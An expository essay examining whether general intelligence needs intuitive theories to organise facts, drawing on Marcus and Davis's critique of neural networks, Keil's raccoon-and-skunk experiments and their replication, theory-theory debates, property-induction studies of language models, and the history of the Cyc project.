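# Why general intelligence may need theories to organise its facts

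## The claim that facts need theories

Cognitive scientists distinguish between knowing a fact and having a theory that connects it to other facts. Someone may know that iguanas and hens lay eggs and that dogs do not. The same person also has a general idea of animals as living things that eat, grow, breed and die, and whose young belong to the same species as their parents. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a machine needs such general ideas, and about whether today's machines, which learn from very large amounts of text and images, have acquired any.

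*Insights for AI from the Human Mind* (2021), an article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, offers AI researchers eleven clues from psychology, linguistics and philosophy. "No fact is an island," they write. They argue that a general intelligence, meaning one that can handle any kind of problem, as people can, will have to embed the facts it acquires in "richer overarching theories" that organise them.

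Their example is a preschool child who sees a photograph of an iguana for the first time. Almost at once the child can pick out iguanas in other photographs, in videos and in real life, and can tell them from kangaroos. The child can also work out that an iguana needs food and air, starts life small, gets bigger, has young and one day dies. Nothing in the photograph shows any of this. The child reasons, probably without noticing, that this thing is an animal, that animals eat and breathe, and hence that iguanas do. The picture supplies the first step and the child's existing beliefs about animals supply the rest. (Recognising the next iguana is a weaker case for theories, since a good eye for shapes might be enough.)

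### What a theory is and what it does

In this debate, a fact is a single piece of knowledge that can stand on its own, such as "iguanas lay eggs". A concept is an idea of a kind of thing, such as iguana or animal, that people use to classify what they encounter. A theory is a connected set of general claims, usually causal, that imply or explain many facts. It need not be scientific, and the person who holds it need not be able to put it into words. Psychologists call theories "intuitive" when people hold them without formal teaching, for instance about living things, objects or other minds.

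A world model is a system's internal account of the states a domain can be in and how they change, used to predict or decide. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of outside reality and of its own possible actions, and so can try out an action before taking it. Theories and world models work together. When a person sees a full bottle sliding towards the edge of a table, they use a piece of theory, the belief that broken bottles leak, to model what will happen next.

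Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese survey of the field, reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains the term has come to stand for everything present AI lacks. Marcus uses it strictly. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), he defined world models as lasting, updatable representations of particular things, much like a video game's record of its characters and their positions. He contrasted this with a definition from DeepMind, under which a world model is any function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The choice of definition matters because, if every good predictor has a world model, hardly anyone could deny that intelligence needs one.

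Those who think minds need theories credit them with four uses:

1. Inferring what was never stated. A child who has seen one picture of an iguana concludes that iguanas breathe.
2. Judging against appearances. Children insist that a raccoon remains a raccoon after surgery has made it look like a skunk, as the psychologist Frank Keil found.
3. Learning from few examples. One photograph is enough for "iguana", because the child already knows what sort of thing an animal is.
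4. Answering new kinds of question. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, describes asking his seven-year-old whether an elephant could go on the mat in "the cat is on the mat". The boy said it depended on the size of the mat.

Marcus also gives an example in which the theory is written out in full. Water in a kettle with its lid on can come out only through the spout. Everyone knows this but almost nobody writes it down, so a machine may never read it. In 2017, Marcus, Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue proposed a set of general axioms from which it can be derived, none of which mentions kettles. One is that two objects cannot overlap in space, and another is that a closed container completely surrounds an inner cavity. Roughly, the kettle's body and lid surround the water everywhere except at the spout, and the water cannot pass through the metal without overlapping with it, so it can leave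 only by the spout. The same axioms would cover an antique kettle with a nearly hidden spout, which a system that had only memorised ordinary kettles might get wrong. However, people wrote these axioms, and in 2020 Marcus knew of no system that could learn them.

### How a neural network learns

Marcus and Davis criticise neural networks, which are programs that turn one list of numbers into another using a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit the examples. A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Nearly all current ones use a design called the transformer, which relates each item in a sequence to the earlier ones.

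Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The model predicts the next piece of a text, the training program adjusts the weights according to the error, and this repeats over an enormous body of writing. Anything the model learns about iguanas is a by-product of this prediction, since nobody enters facts into it directly.

Fine-tuning means training the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. This changes the weights again, so developers can use it to add knowledge or alter how the model behaves.

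In-context learning does not change a model's weights. The user puts information in the prompt, and the model uses it to answer. Marcus imagines a new gadget called a Framulator, which people would quickly learn to use. A language model can answer questions about a Framulator if the prompt contains the manual, but in a new conversation without the manual, the model no longer has that information.

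Data always fit more than one pattern, and a learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to settle on. Marcus illustrates this with an experiment he first published in 1998. A small network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers, but it is trained only on even numbers, which all end in 0. It then copies new even numbers correctly, but when given 1111, it typically answers 1110. A person given the same examples would settle on "copy the number", whereas the network's behaviour fits "copy the first three digits and end with 0". Both rules fit every training example. Adding layers did not fix the problem, though Marcus notes that such results depend heavily on how the experimenter encodes the numbers.

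A theory also acts as an inductive bias. A child who believes that animals produce young of their own kind has already ruled out most guesses about what will hatch from an iguana's egg.

### What Marcus and Davis thought was missing

In *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, Marcus and Davis trace the failings of neural networks to how the networks represent facts. In older AI, programmers wrote facts as propositions, statements that are either true or false. For example, they would enter that President Kennedy visited Berlin in June 1963 and that Berlin is part of Germany. With the added rule that anyone who visits part of a country visits the country, the program could conclude that Kennedy visited Germany. A neural network instead holds vectors, long lists of numbers that roughly capture what is going on. Marcus and Davis argue that reasoning goes wrong once the facts are fuzzy.

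People keep track of individual things. They know, for example, that their own car has a dent in the trunk and that they replaced its transmission last year. On this account, neural networks mostly learn what cars in general are like, and have nothing like a database entry for one particular car that they could update when it changes.

The evidence of the time fitted the diagnosis. BERT, a language model from Google, could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Marcus and Davis cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as another example of poor reasoning. Its predecessor, GPT-2, went by appearances when it completed a sentence by concluding that an aeroplane painted to look like a dragon would be a dragon. Asked to continue a sentence about the covered kettle, GPT-2 wrote that the water came out of the top half. Google's chatbot Meena named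 the same band as its favourite and its least favourite within two turns, so it evidently kept no record even of what it had just said. Marcus concluded in *The Next Decade in AI* that GPT-2 was "a model of word usage, not a model of ideas".

A critic picked these examples and gave no success rates, and Marcus granted that GPT-2 got such things right some of the time. The examples showed that the models were unreliable, but could not show that they had nothing like a theory.

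These examples are now out of date as evidence about machines. The leading models of 2026 routinely answer questions like the one about the trophies correctly, and they still store what they learn in weights and vectors. This casts doubt on the part of the diagnosis that says fuzzy storage leads to faulty reasoning. Either vectors can support exact inference, or later systems contain something that works like propositions, though nobody put it there by hand.

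### Useful, necessary, symbolic, innate

"Facts need theories" can mean at least four things: that theories are useful to an intelligent system, that general intelligence requires them, that they must be explicit and symbolic (written in something like logic or computer code), or that some of them must be innate, present before learning starts. Someone could think theories are necessary and still expect a neural network to learn all of them from data. Marcus and Davis hold all four claims, but are more confident in some than in others.

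Marcus claims without hedging that structured, abstract and often causal knowledge is a "prerequisite to robust intelligence", the kind that copes with situations its designers never foresaw. This is a much stronger claim than that theories are useful, which hardly anyone disputes. He argues that the world contains too many situations for a system to memorise, so it must derive what it needs from general truths. But this leaves open how a system must hold those truths. The remaining support is that people seem to reason from theories and that the machines of 2020 reasoned badly without them. Neither rules out another approach, and Marcus and Davis themselves allow that machines need not replicate the human mind.

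The case for symbols rests on results such as the neural network's failure to copy 1111. The program y = x gives the answer for every number, including those it has never processed, because the variable x can stand for any of them. Marcus argues that operations over variables are the only known way to handle abstract knowledge reliably. He wants to keep neural networks for learning and add program-like reasoning, in hybrids now usually called neuro-symbolic systems.

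Marcus also concedes that a neural network might turn out, on inspection, to implement symbols without its designers intending it, and he would then count its success as a victory for both symbols and networks. This makes his claim harder to test, because good performance alone could not refute it. Someone would have to look inside a successful network and find nothing that corresponds to variables and operations on them, and he accepts that this would be a defeat.

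Belle and Marcus (2026) put the claim a little more cautiously in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. They write that neuro-symbolic AI is "likely necessary" for progress because reliable answers about objects require world models, which neuro-symbolic systems can provide. However, this argument does not show that only neuro-symbolic systems can provide world models.

Marcus proposes that AI systems should start with basic frameworks for time, space and causality, and he "strongly suspects" that serious progress depends on them. He reasons that a learner that starts with more has fewer possibilities to search. He cites Yann LeCun's 1989 work on networks that read handwritten digits. LeCun built in convolution, in effect the assumption that a shape is the same shape wherever it appears in the image, and his network was more accurate than a simpler one without it. This is good evidence that some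 built-in structure helps, but building in ideas about cause and effect would be a much larger step. In a 2019 debate, the neural-network researcher Yoshua Bengio told Marcus that he accepted convolution, which takes about three lines of code, but was wary of going far beyond it.

Marcus expects a machine to learn most of what it knows, and has never thought that everything could be innate. He considers Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write common sense into a computer by hand, inadequate on its own. He has kept to this middle position, arguing in Marketplace's *large language models versus world models* (2025) that people should program some of the rules of the world into AI systems.

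### The complaint in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Marcus could no longer use his example of trophies on a table, so he turned to chess. ChatGPT correctly explained to him in detail that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but a reader then sent him a game in which ChatGPT's queen jumped over a knight. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, to make illegal moves after as few as four moves. Stating a theory and using it are evidently separate abilities. A model that can recite the rules has them in some sense, but in these games the models did not track the board well enough to apply them.

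This led Marcus to the sweeping conclusion that language models never form proper world models of anything. He pointed out that nobody can find where a model stores its information about a given person. ChatGPT had called the American actor Harry Shearer British, although Shearer's Wikipedia page gives his birthplace as Los Angeles. Marcus did accept one solid result against his view, a 2023 finding that a network trained on the board game Othello kept a model of the board. Language models remained weak at chess for some time. In July 2026, jonathan (2026), a blogger at York University in Canada, still rated them as barely novices.

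Marcus changed his account of what such systems can do after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The ARC Prize organisation had tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra scored 63%, or 99% with additional software around the model, and did better than people on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize reported that it did so by building a compact symbolic model of each environment, recording the state of the parts and working out what each control did. Marcus had been asking for something close to this. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic world models, and said the key question was now how robust the ability is.

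Marcus has some right to feel vindicated. If a model does its best work by writing down a theory of the situation, theories are at least useful, and here the theory was explicit. The result gives much less support to innate frameworks, because Astra may have learned to build such theories from data. OpenAI may instead have designed the system to build them, but Marcus himself complained that outsiders know too little about how it works to say.

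Marcus later discussed how far the ability reaches. When OpenAI published a large batch of new mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might equally be a clever method that works only where software can check every answer, as in mathematics. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He added that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that a machine with general intelligence would not have needed this guidance.

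## Children asked whether a raccoon can become a skunk

The psychological evidence Marcus and Davis rely on most comes from Frank Keil's *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989). Keil told children stories in which doctors alter a thing until it looks like something else, and then asked what it was. Because the thing's new appearance conflicts with its history, the stories test whether children will go against appearances when they decide what it is.

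In the best-known story, the doctors shave a raccoon's fur, dye it black with a white stripe, and implant something that makes the animal smell like a skunk. The child sees a picture of the animal before the operation and another after it, then says whether it is now a raccoon or a skunk. Other stories are about artefacts, things that people make for a purpose. In the video journal JoVE's teaching version, the doctors saw off a coffeepot's handle and spout, seal it up, cut a window in it and fill it with bird food. The interviewer also asks the child to explain each answer. An answer scores 1 if the child says the thing has become something else, 2 if unsure, and 3 if the child says it is still what it was.

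Keil published his average scores as graphs, and Asplin (1998) estimated the numbers from them in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*. For living things, the average was about 1.75 among five-year-olds, 2.5 among seven-year-olds and 2.8 among nine-year-olds. For artefacts, it stayed between 1.2 and 1.4.

The youngest children, then, tended to accept the change or could not decide. Marcus and Davis give no ages in *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, and write that the children were convinced the raccoon would remain a raccoon. This is a fair description of the nine-year-olds, but it is wrong about the five-year-olds. (They are right that the children did not reason this way about the coffeepot, and that holds at every age.)

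The slip matters because the child in the iguana example is a preschooler. A five-year-old already knows a lot about animals and learns about new ones quickly, yet will often agree that surgery has turned a raccoon into a skunk. If young children have general intelligence, it does not depend on a firm belief that an animal's insides or ancestry determine what it is. The experiment is better evidence that children build such a theory over several years than that they need it to start learning.

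Five-year-olds do not judge by appearances alone, however. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf, reviewing this research in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, notes that children of every age strongly resisted the idea that an animal could become a plant. Keil also told younger children a story in which the animal only wears a costume. Three-year-olds understood that it was still the same animal, but two-year-olds did not. In other stories, an animal looks and acts like a horse but turns out to have the insides, parents and babies of a cow. Five-year-olds called it a horse, seven-year-olds were more likely to call it a cow, and adults were nearly certain it was a cow. Keil concluded that children begin with a sparse theory of what makes an animal the kind it is, and gradually add causal ideas about growth, ancestry and insides.

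### The same stories with a fixed script

Keil's interviewers knew what he expected. They could challenge a child's answer, and sometimes they told the child what kind of babies the altered animal had. Asplin, a master's student with Marcus on her thesis committee, worried that such questioning might lead children towards the expected answer. She repeated the experiment with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults, using a fixed script and an interviewer who did not know the hypotheses. She also asked every participant what kind of young the altered animal or plant would have, and scored the answers in the same way, giving 3 for the original kind. Her average scores for familiar animals and plants, and for artefacts, were as follows.

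| Group | What is it now? (living things) | What is it now? (artefacts) | What young will it have? (living things) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-year-olds | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| Ten-year-olds | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Adults | 1.78 | 1.00 | 2.27 |

As in Keil's study, answers about living things differed more from answers about artefacts among older participants, but Asplin's participants scored far lower. Her adults scored about the same as Keil's five-year-olds, whereas Kelemen and Carey (2007) describe Keil's adults as declining to call such an animal a skunk. Asplin thought that Keil's probing interviews might have made children think harder, or might have led them to believe that their first answer was wrong. Her data cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, people do not seem to consult a theory of biology automatically when asked what an animal is.

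The problem may lie partly in the wording, because "What is it now?" can mean "What would you call it?" The question about young is less open to that reading. Eight of the 45 participants, four of them adults, consistently answered that the living thing had changed kind but that its young would still belong to the old kind. The babies had also troubled some of Keil's kindergartners, although they eventually decided that the animal had changed. These people have a belief about inheritance, but they do not connect it to what they call the animal.

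Their reasons also changed with age. Across the experiment, seven-year-olds gave a biological reason once, ten-year-olds 24 times and adults 46 times. Reasons based on appearance fell from 168 to 119, so even the adults mentioned appearance more than twice as often as biology.

Asplin also included living things that the participants had probably never heard of, such as the hoatzin, a bird that climbs trees with its wings. In her story, surgeons make it look like a goose. Marcus had argued that people can work out for themselves that hoatzins have baby hoatzins, and that this takes a rule with a variable: if an animal belongs to species Y, so do its young. He contrasted this with a simple neural network that has one output unit for each kind of young. Training on other animals would make such a network keep the hoatzin unit off, so it could never give the right answer.

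The participants treated the unfamiliar cases almost exactly like the familiar ones. On the question about young, the average score was 1.45 in the youngest group, 1.79 in the middle group and 2.14 in the oldest. This is good evidence that people extend a general belief about reproduction to new species, as a theory should allow. It is weaker evidence for a rule written in symbols. In the story of the soursop, a Caribbean fruit, the interviewer asked whether the seeds would grow into a soursop plant or a cucumber plant, so the participant only had to choose between two names. The argument against networks also depended on a particular network design. A language model builds words out of smaller pieces and can produce a name that first appears in the prompt.

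### Why similarity seemed too weak

Keil's results helped psychologists defend the view that theories hold our concepts together, which they call the "theory theory" of concepts. The dominant view in the late 1970s, which owed most to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, was that people classify things by similarity. A person who has met many trees stores a prototype, a summary of what trees are typically like, and counts a new thing as a tree if it shares enough of the important features. By that standard, an animal that looks and smells like a skunk should count as a skunk. The prototype view explains the five-year-olds' answers fairly well but has trouble explaining the nine-year-olds' answers.

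Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made the general case against explaining concepts by similarity in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985). They argued that any two things share endlessly many features. A plum and a lawnmower, for example, both weigh less than ten tonnes, both take up space, and neither can hear. Two things are therefore similar only relative to a choice of features and a judgement of how much each one matters. A similarity-based account of concepts needs to explain where that choice comes from, but prototype theorists simply assumed it.

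They added that a list of features leaves out how the features are connected. A sports car has a big engine, goes fast, makes a noise and costs a lot. People know that the engine makes the car fast and noisy, and that the speed is part of why it costs a lot. These connections make "sports car" a sensible category, whereas "things within 100 feet of the Eiffel Tower" is arbitrary.

Murphy and Medin argued that classifying something often means explaining it. When a man at a party jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on, the other guests conclude that he is drunk. They have a rough idea of what alcohol does to judgement, and drunkenness would explain what they saw, even though jumping into pools fully clothed is surely not on anyone's list of the typical features of drunk people. On this view, theories determine which features matter and how they are linked.

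The first part of the argument shows that something must select and weigh features, but not that a theory does this. Evolution may have fixed some of the weights in our senses, and a learner could discover others by noticing which features help to predict the rest, as the neural-network account of these findings proposes. The pool example is more persuasive, because it is hard to see what besides causal knowledge could connect jumping into a pool with being drunk. But the case is unusual, since people don't need a theory of cats to recognise an ordinary cat.

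Experiments with adults support Murphy and Medin on the main point. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman asked people to rate numbers as examples of an odd number, from 1 (very good) to 7 (very poor). The number 3 averaged 1.6 and 447 averaged 3.7, yet every participant agreed that it made no sense to ask to what degree 447 was an odd number. People therefore have a sense of what is typical of a category and a separate understanding of what determines membership in it.

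Woo-kyoung Ahn and Nancy Kim have looked at causes directly. In their work, which Weiskopf describes, participants judged two patients more alike if they had the same virus but different symptoms than if they had the same cough caused by different viruses. Murphy found that people learned a category more easily when its features made sense together, such as a vehicle that drives on glaciers and has treads, heavy insulation and white paint. This finding is relevant to learning from few examples, and it shows that background theories help. Participants also learned the less coherent categories, but more slowly.

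### Children who revise their theories

If older children have a theory that younger ones lack, they may have developed it by adding facts to an earlier theory or, more drastically, by changing the concepts they use to state the facts. The psychologist Susan Carey argued in *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985) that children sometimes change their concepts. Physicists did this when they found that "mass" had covered two quantities that they needed to tell apart.

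Carey's main example is the concept of a living thing. She taught children that people have an organ called a spleen and asked what else has one. Four-year-olds said that dogs and bees do too, but when they were taught that another animal had a new organ, they rarely said that people had it. By the age of ten, this difference had disappeared. The youngest children also explained eating and breathing by what people want and plan, as they would explain going to a party. Carey concluded that young children understand animals through a theory of human behaviour, and later develop a theory of biology from it.

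Marcus and Davis credit a preschooler with inferring that iguanas eat and breathe, but Carey found that four- and five-year-olds were reluctant to say that living things other than people eat or breathe. Researchers have argued ever since about how much preschoolers understand about biology. Susan Gelman, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, reports that children as young as three use an object's category to infer facts about it. In other experiments, four- and five-year-olds judged that an animal without its insides would no longer be the same kind of thing. *To Be or Not to Be* (2026), a study of how people judge altered foods, cites several findings that children give more weight to internal properties by the age of four. However, *Like father like son* presents four studies against the claim that preschoolers understand biological inheritance.

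Much of this conflict comes from the questions that researchers ask. Toddlers of 30 months will extend a property from one bug to another that looks quite different if an adult calls both bugs. To do this, a child must assume that things with the same name share hidden properties, but need not know why. Explaining why a raccoon's babies will be raccoons takes more understanding. The toddlers' skill is enough for much of the inference in the iguana example, and it requires much less than a theory of biology.

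Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff went further than Carey in *Words, Thoughts, and Theories* (1997), arguing that children revise theories from evidence as scientists do, beginning in infancy. Six-month-old babies do not search for an object hidden behind a screen. At nine months they do, and Gopnik and Meltzoff think the babies have worked out that a screen makes things invisible. Until about twelve months, though, babies who watch an object disappear under one cover and then under another look under the first. Gopnik and Meltzoff treat this as a supplementary hypothesis, that objects will be where they appeared before, which babies give up when it keeps failing. Between 12 and 18 months, children play hiding games over and over, as if they were running experiments.

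Luc Faucher and six colleagues objected in 2002 that science depends on teaching, authority and shared rules about evidence, all of which are missing from this account of a baby learning alone from data. Defenders can answer that the core of science is revising theories in light of evidence and that culture improves on this later, or they can accept the objection and give culture a larger part in childhood too. The second answer seems to fit Keil's findings better, since adults tell children a great deal about animals' insides and parents between the ages of five and nine. His experiment shows that the older children have a theory and use it, but it can't show whether any of them invented it.

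### How thin a theory can be

Keil himself helped produce one of the most damaging findings for the idea that people hold rich theories. In 2002 he and Leonid Rozenblit asked adults how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught the participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants rated all 48 items and then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four. After that they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

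People rated their understanding of the devices lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as the names of capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence cannot fully explain it. Later researchers have found the illusion in children, and in both experts and novices. One explanation, from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts make it work. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also count information they could easily look up or get from an AI as their own knowledge.

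People can have this illusion and still have theories. An adult who cannot explain how a zipper works still knows that the slider brings the teeth together. Someone who could not say what DNA does may be quite sure that a raccoon is a raccoon because of something inside it that it got from its parents. Psychologists call this kind of belief an essence placeholder, because it stands in for an explanation the person doesn't have. It is enough for someone to judge that a raccoon is still a raccoon after surgery makes it look like a skunk, but it is much less than the rich theories Marcus and Davis have in mind.

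Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, argues that intuitive physics is "knowledge in pieces", a large collection of small ideas that each come to mind only in some situations. He denies that these ideas form even a thin theory. One is that more effort brings more result, and another is that things have a stronger effect when they are closer. The second holds for campfires but leads some people to think that summer is hot because the Earth is nearer the Sun. DiSessa describes a student who correctly explained that only gravity acts on a ball once it has left the thrower's hand. When he asked her what happened at the top of the throw, she said that the upward force from the hand balanced gravity there.

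Proponents of intuitive theories reply that children are more consistent than this suggests. Christos Ioannides and Stella Vosniadou reported in 2002 that most of the Greek children they interviewed used "force" with one consistent meaning. Two years later, diSessa and two colleagues asked American children similar questions and found much less consistency. Intuitive biology may be more orderly than intuitive physics, but Asplin's eight participants, who thought that the animal had changed and its young had not, look very much like people with knowledge in pieces.

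The remaining complaint is that nobody has said clearly what a theory is. In 1989 Keil called this "the single most important problem for future research". Gopnik and Meltzoff later proposed a demanding definition, in which a theory is abstract, coherent and causal, specifies what sorts of thing exist, provides predictions and explanations, and changes in response to evidence. But people have many concepts without any theory of this kind. Someone can have the concept of billiards while knowing only that it is a game a bit like pool. Carey answers that an educated person has only about a dozen theories, each roughly the size of a university subject, and that most concepts belong to one of them. Others relax the definition until even a sketchy causal idea counts, which weakens the claim just as a loose definition of "world model" does.

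Marcus and Davis need only the claim that people's concepts are embedded in theories, which Weiskopf calls scarcely controversial, provided that people have theories at all. They do not need the strongest form of the theory view, which says that a concept's place in a theory makes it the concept it is. That form oddly implies that a child and a biologist cannot both be thinking about animals, because their theories differ.

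The objections weaken the support that human psychology gives the argument. People clearly use causal beliefs to go beyond appearances and to learn faster. But these beliefs are mostly sketchy and local, people do not always apply them, and they rely on experts for the rest. If human intelligence depends on theories, they are rather poor ones, and the human case gives little reason to think that a machine would need better ones.

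### Language models and the spread of new facts

Psychologists who study concepts often use property induction, in which a person learns that one thing has some property and judges what else has it. Told that robins have sesamoid bones, most people think that sparrows probably have them too, and are less sure about whales. The method can also test whether a machine can infer what it was never told, because an experimenter can invent the property and so rule out recall.

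In an influential early comparison, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), Siddharth Suresh and colleagues used three standard psychology tasks to work out which concepts people and models treat as alike. People's answers implied much the same arrangement of concepts across tasks, cultures and languages. A model's answers on any single task were fairly similar to people's, but the arrangement they implied varied more from task to task. This suggested that the models had no single organisation of concepts behind their answers. Those models are now several generations old, so the finding is a poor guide to current ones.

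In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) gave models a test that Susan Gelman and her colleagues designed for children in 2002. A participant learns that all bears, some bears, or simply "bears" have a made-up property, and then judges whether a particular bear has it. Adults and four-year-olds are most likely to say yes after "all bears", less likely after "bears" and least likely after "some bears". "Bears have the T9 hormone" is a claim about bears as a kind, and one bear without the hormone would not refute it. Many of the facts in a theory of animals take this form.

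The researchers began with ten models that accept images as well as text, and gave them preliminary tests like the children's. Each model had to recognise animals and objects in photographs and show that it understood "all" and "some". Only two, the versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, did well enough to continue. Both showed the human ordering across 100 categories, with and without pictures. The larger model internally represented sentences about "all bears" and "every bear" similarly, despite their different wording, and represented sentences about "some bears" differently.

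This shows that a small model can learn from data how broadly a general statement applies. The test is weaker evidence about whether the model has a theory of bears, since the same answers would be right if "bears" were a nonsense word. Subject matter did have one effect, which was that both models were less likely to extend a plain general statement, such as "bears have the T9 hormone", when it was about inanimate things. But people make most such statements about animals, and the models may simply have learned that pattern.

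Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, asked how property induction arises. They invented eight creatures with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree with three levels of branching. Creatures on the same branch share properties, and those on the same twig share the most. The researchers turned the properties into ordinary-looking sentences, none of which mentions the tree, and mixed them into the continued pretraining of small open models, where they made up about 2 to 4% of the text. They also gave one creature a property that its nearest relative never received in training. The training text might include "bisder chubbles bragely", for instance, but no such sentence about the ruper, which sits on the same twig.

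The researchers then measured how probable the model found "ruper chubbles bragely", and compared this with properties that belonged to more distant creatures. They called the difference the induction advantage:

induction advantage = log p(P | E) − average of log p(C | E)

Here E is the creature (the ruper), P is the property of its closest relative, and each C is a property of a creature further away. The researchers averaged the result over several ways of wording the sentence. A score of zero would mean the model extends new facts to near and distant relatives alike.

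The models favoured close relatives. This advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, leaving nothing to show which creatures belonged together. The researchers also looked for the tree inside the models by grouping the internal vectors for the eight names. In one model with a billion weights, this recovered the whole tree without error. The model had therefore organised its facts, although it was trained only to predict text, and it had done so with the kind of vectors that Marcus and Davis thought too fuzzy.

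Sobotka and colleagues also found that the advantage was smaller in larger models given the same amount of data. They suspect that a large model can memorise each fact quickly and so has less need to find the pattern, and they confirmed that the larger models did memorise faster. Additional ordinary pretraining beforehand increased the advantage. The models tested had at most 7 billion weights. The leading models have far more weights and far more training, which had opposite effects here, so the experiment does not settle how strongly they generalise in this way. The organisation was also fragile. It faded once the training text no longer supported it, and a few sentences in a prompt could make a model regroup the creatures.

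A tree of shared properties is still not a theory in the sense that Murphy and Medin intended. It contains no causes, and similarity alone could produce it, because creatures that share many properties end up close together and a new fact about one is extended to those nearby. In 2025 Juan Diego Rodriguez, Aaron Mueller and Kanishka Misra tried to separate the influence of formal categories from that of similarity in models trained to follow instructions. They found that both helped to explain which properties the models extended. People do much the same, but this resemblance doesn't show that the models reason from causes.

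Unlike these induction tests, Keil's question sets similarity against category, so it would reveal more. Asking a current model about the raccoon would prove little, since the story appears in textbooks, encyclopedias and Marcus and Davis's own article, and the model could repeat the expected answer. A fair test would follow Asplin and use unfamiliar creatures, with surgery that nobody has written about. It would have to ask what the creature's young would be as well as what the creature is called, since that is where her adult participants' answers differed.

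## Cyc, an attempt to write the theories by hand

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to supply the common sense that other programs lacked. People wrote its general claims one at a time in a logical language, so there is no doubt that it contains something like theories, whereas researchers can only work out indirectly whether a language model does. Ernest Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, calls Cyc the largest and most important project of its kind. It is the closest anyone has come to directly testing the view that a machine's theories should be explicit.

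*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that the project's first eleven years took about 100 person-years of work and produced roughly a million hand-written axioms, statements that the system takes as given. By 2023, the project had taken 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of axioms, according to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023). Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025) gives the total as 30 million rules and the cost as $200 million.

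### Why Lenat thought knowledge was the bottleneck

Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum set out the reasoning in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). Feigenbaum had helped build Dendral, a program that works out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. For the formula C20H43N, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Knowledge of chemical bonds, mass spectra and basic chemistry cut this to about 1.07 million, and rules of thumb for reading one more kind of measurement left only one. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that such programs, known as expert systems, worked well because of their specific knowledge, and that clever search methods contributed little.

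Expert systems worked well in one narrow field and failed absurdly outside it. A program for diagnosing skin diseases, they wrote, might decide that an old car with reddish spots had measles. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics or, if that fails, on common knowledge about machines, such as that switching them off and on sometimes helps. The programs lacked this general knowledge, most of which is so familiar that people rarely state it.

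Lenat had already tried to build machines that discover things for themselves. His program AM began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. AM and its successor, Eurisko, produced many surprising results but then stopped finding new ones. He blamed the small stock of knowledge they started with. The advice in the 1987 paper is "To get ahead, get a theory," since a learner that knows very little can't easily tell which of its generalisations will be useful.

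The plan therefore had three stages. People would first enter a large body of common sense by hand. Once the system knew enough, it would learn faster by reading, and after it had caught up with human knowledge it would do its own research. The idea that learning speeds up by itself once a system knows enough is called the knowledge-threshold hypothesis. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that just under a million "frames", each roughly one concept and what people know about it, would bring a large improvement. They expected this to take two person-centuries, $50 million and about ten years. One of the estimates behind the number of frames came from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who supposed that people store four lasting memories an hour for the 200,000 hours until adulthood, or 800,000 in total.

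They claimed "overwhelming evidence" that knowledge matters, but only a "moderate basis" for their three-stage timetable.

### General rules and what follows from them

Cyc's staff read encyclopedia articles and other texts, looking for what each writer had taken for granted. If a text says that someone led a horse into a barn while its head was still wet, readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", they know it refers to the barn. So the staff recorded that horses have heads and barns have roofs. They then looked for the most general version of each claim that was still usually true. "Different horses don't share a leg", for example, became "different physical objects don't share physical parts".

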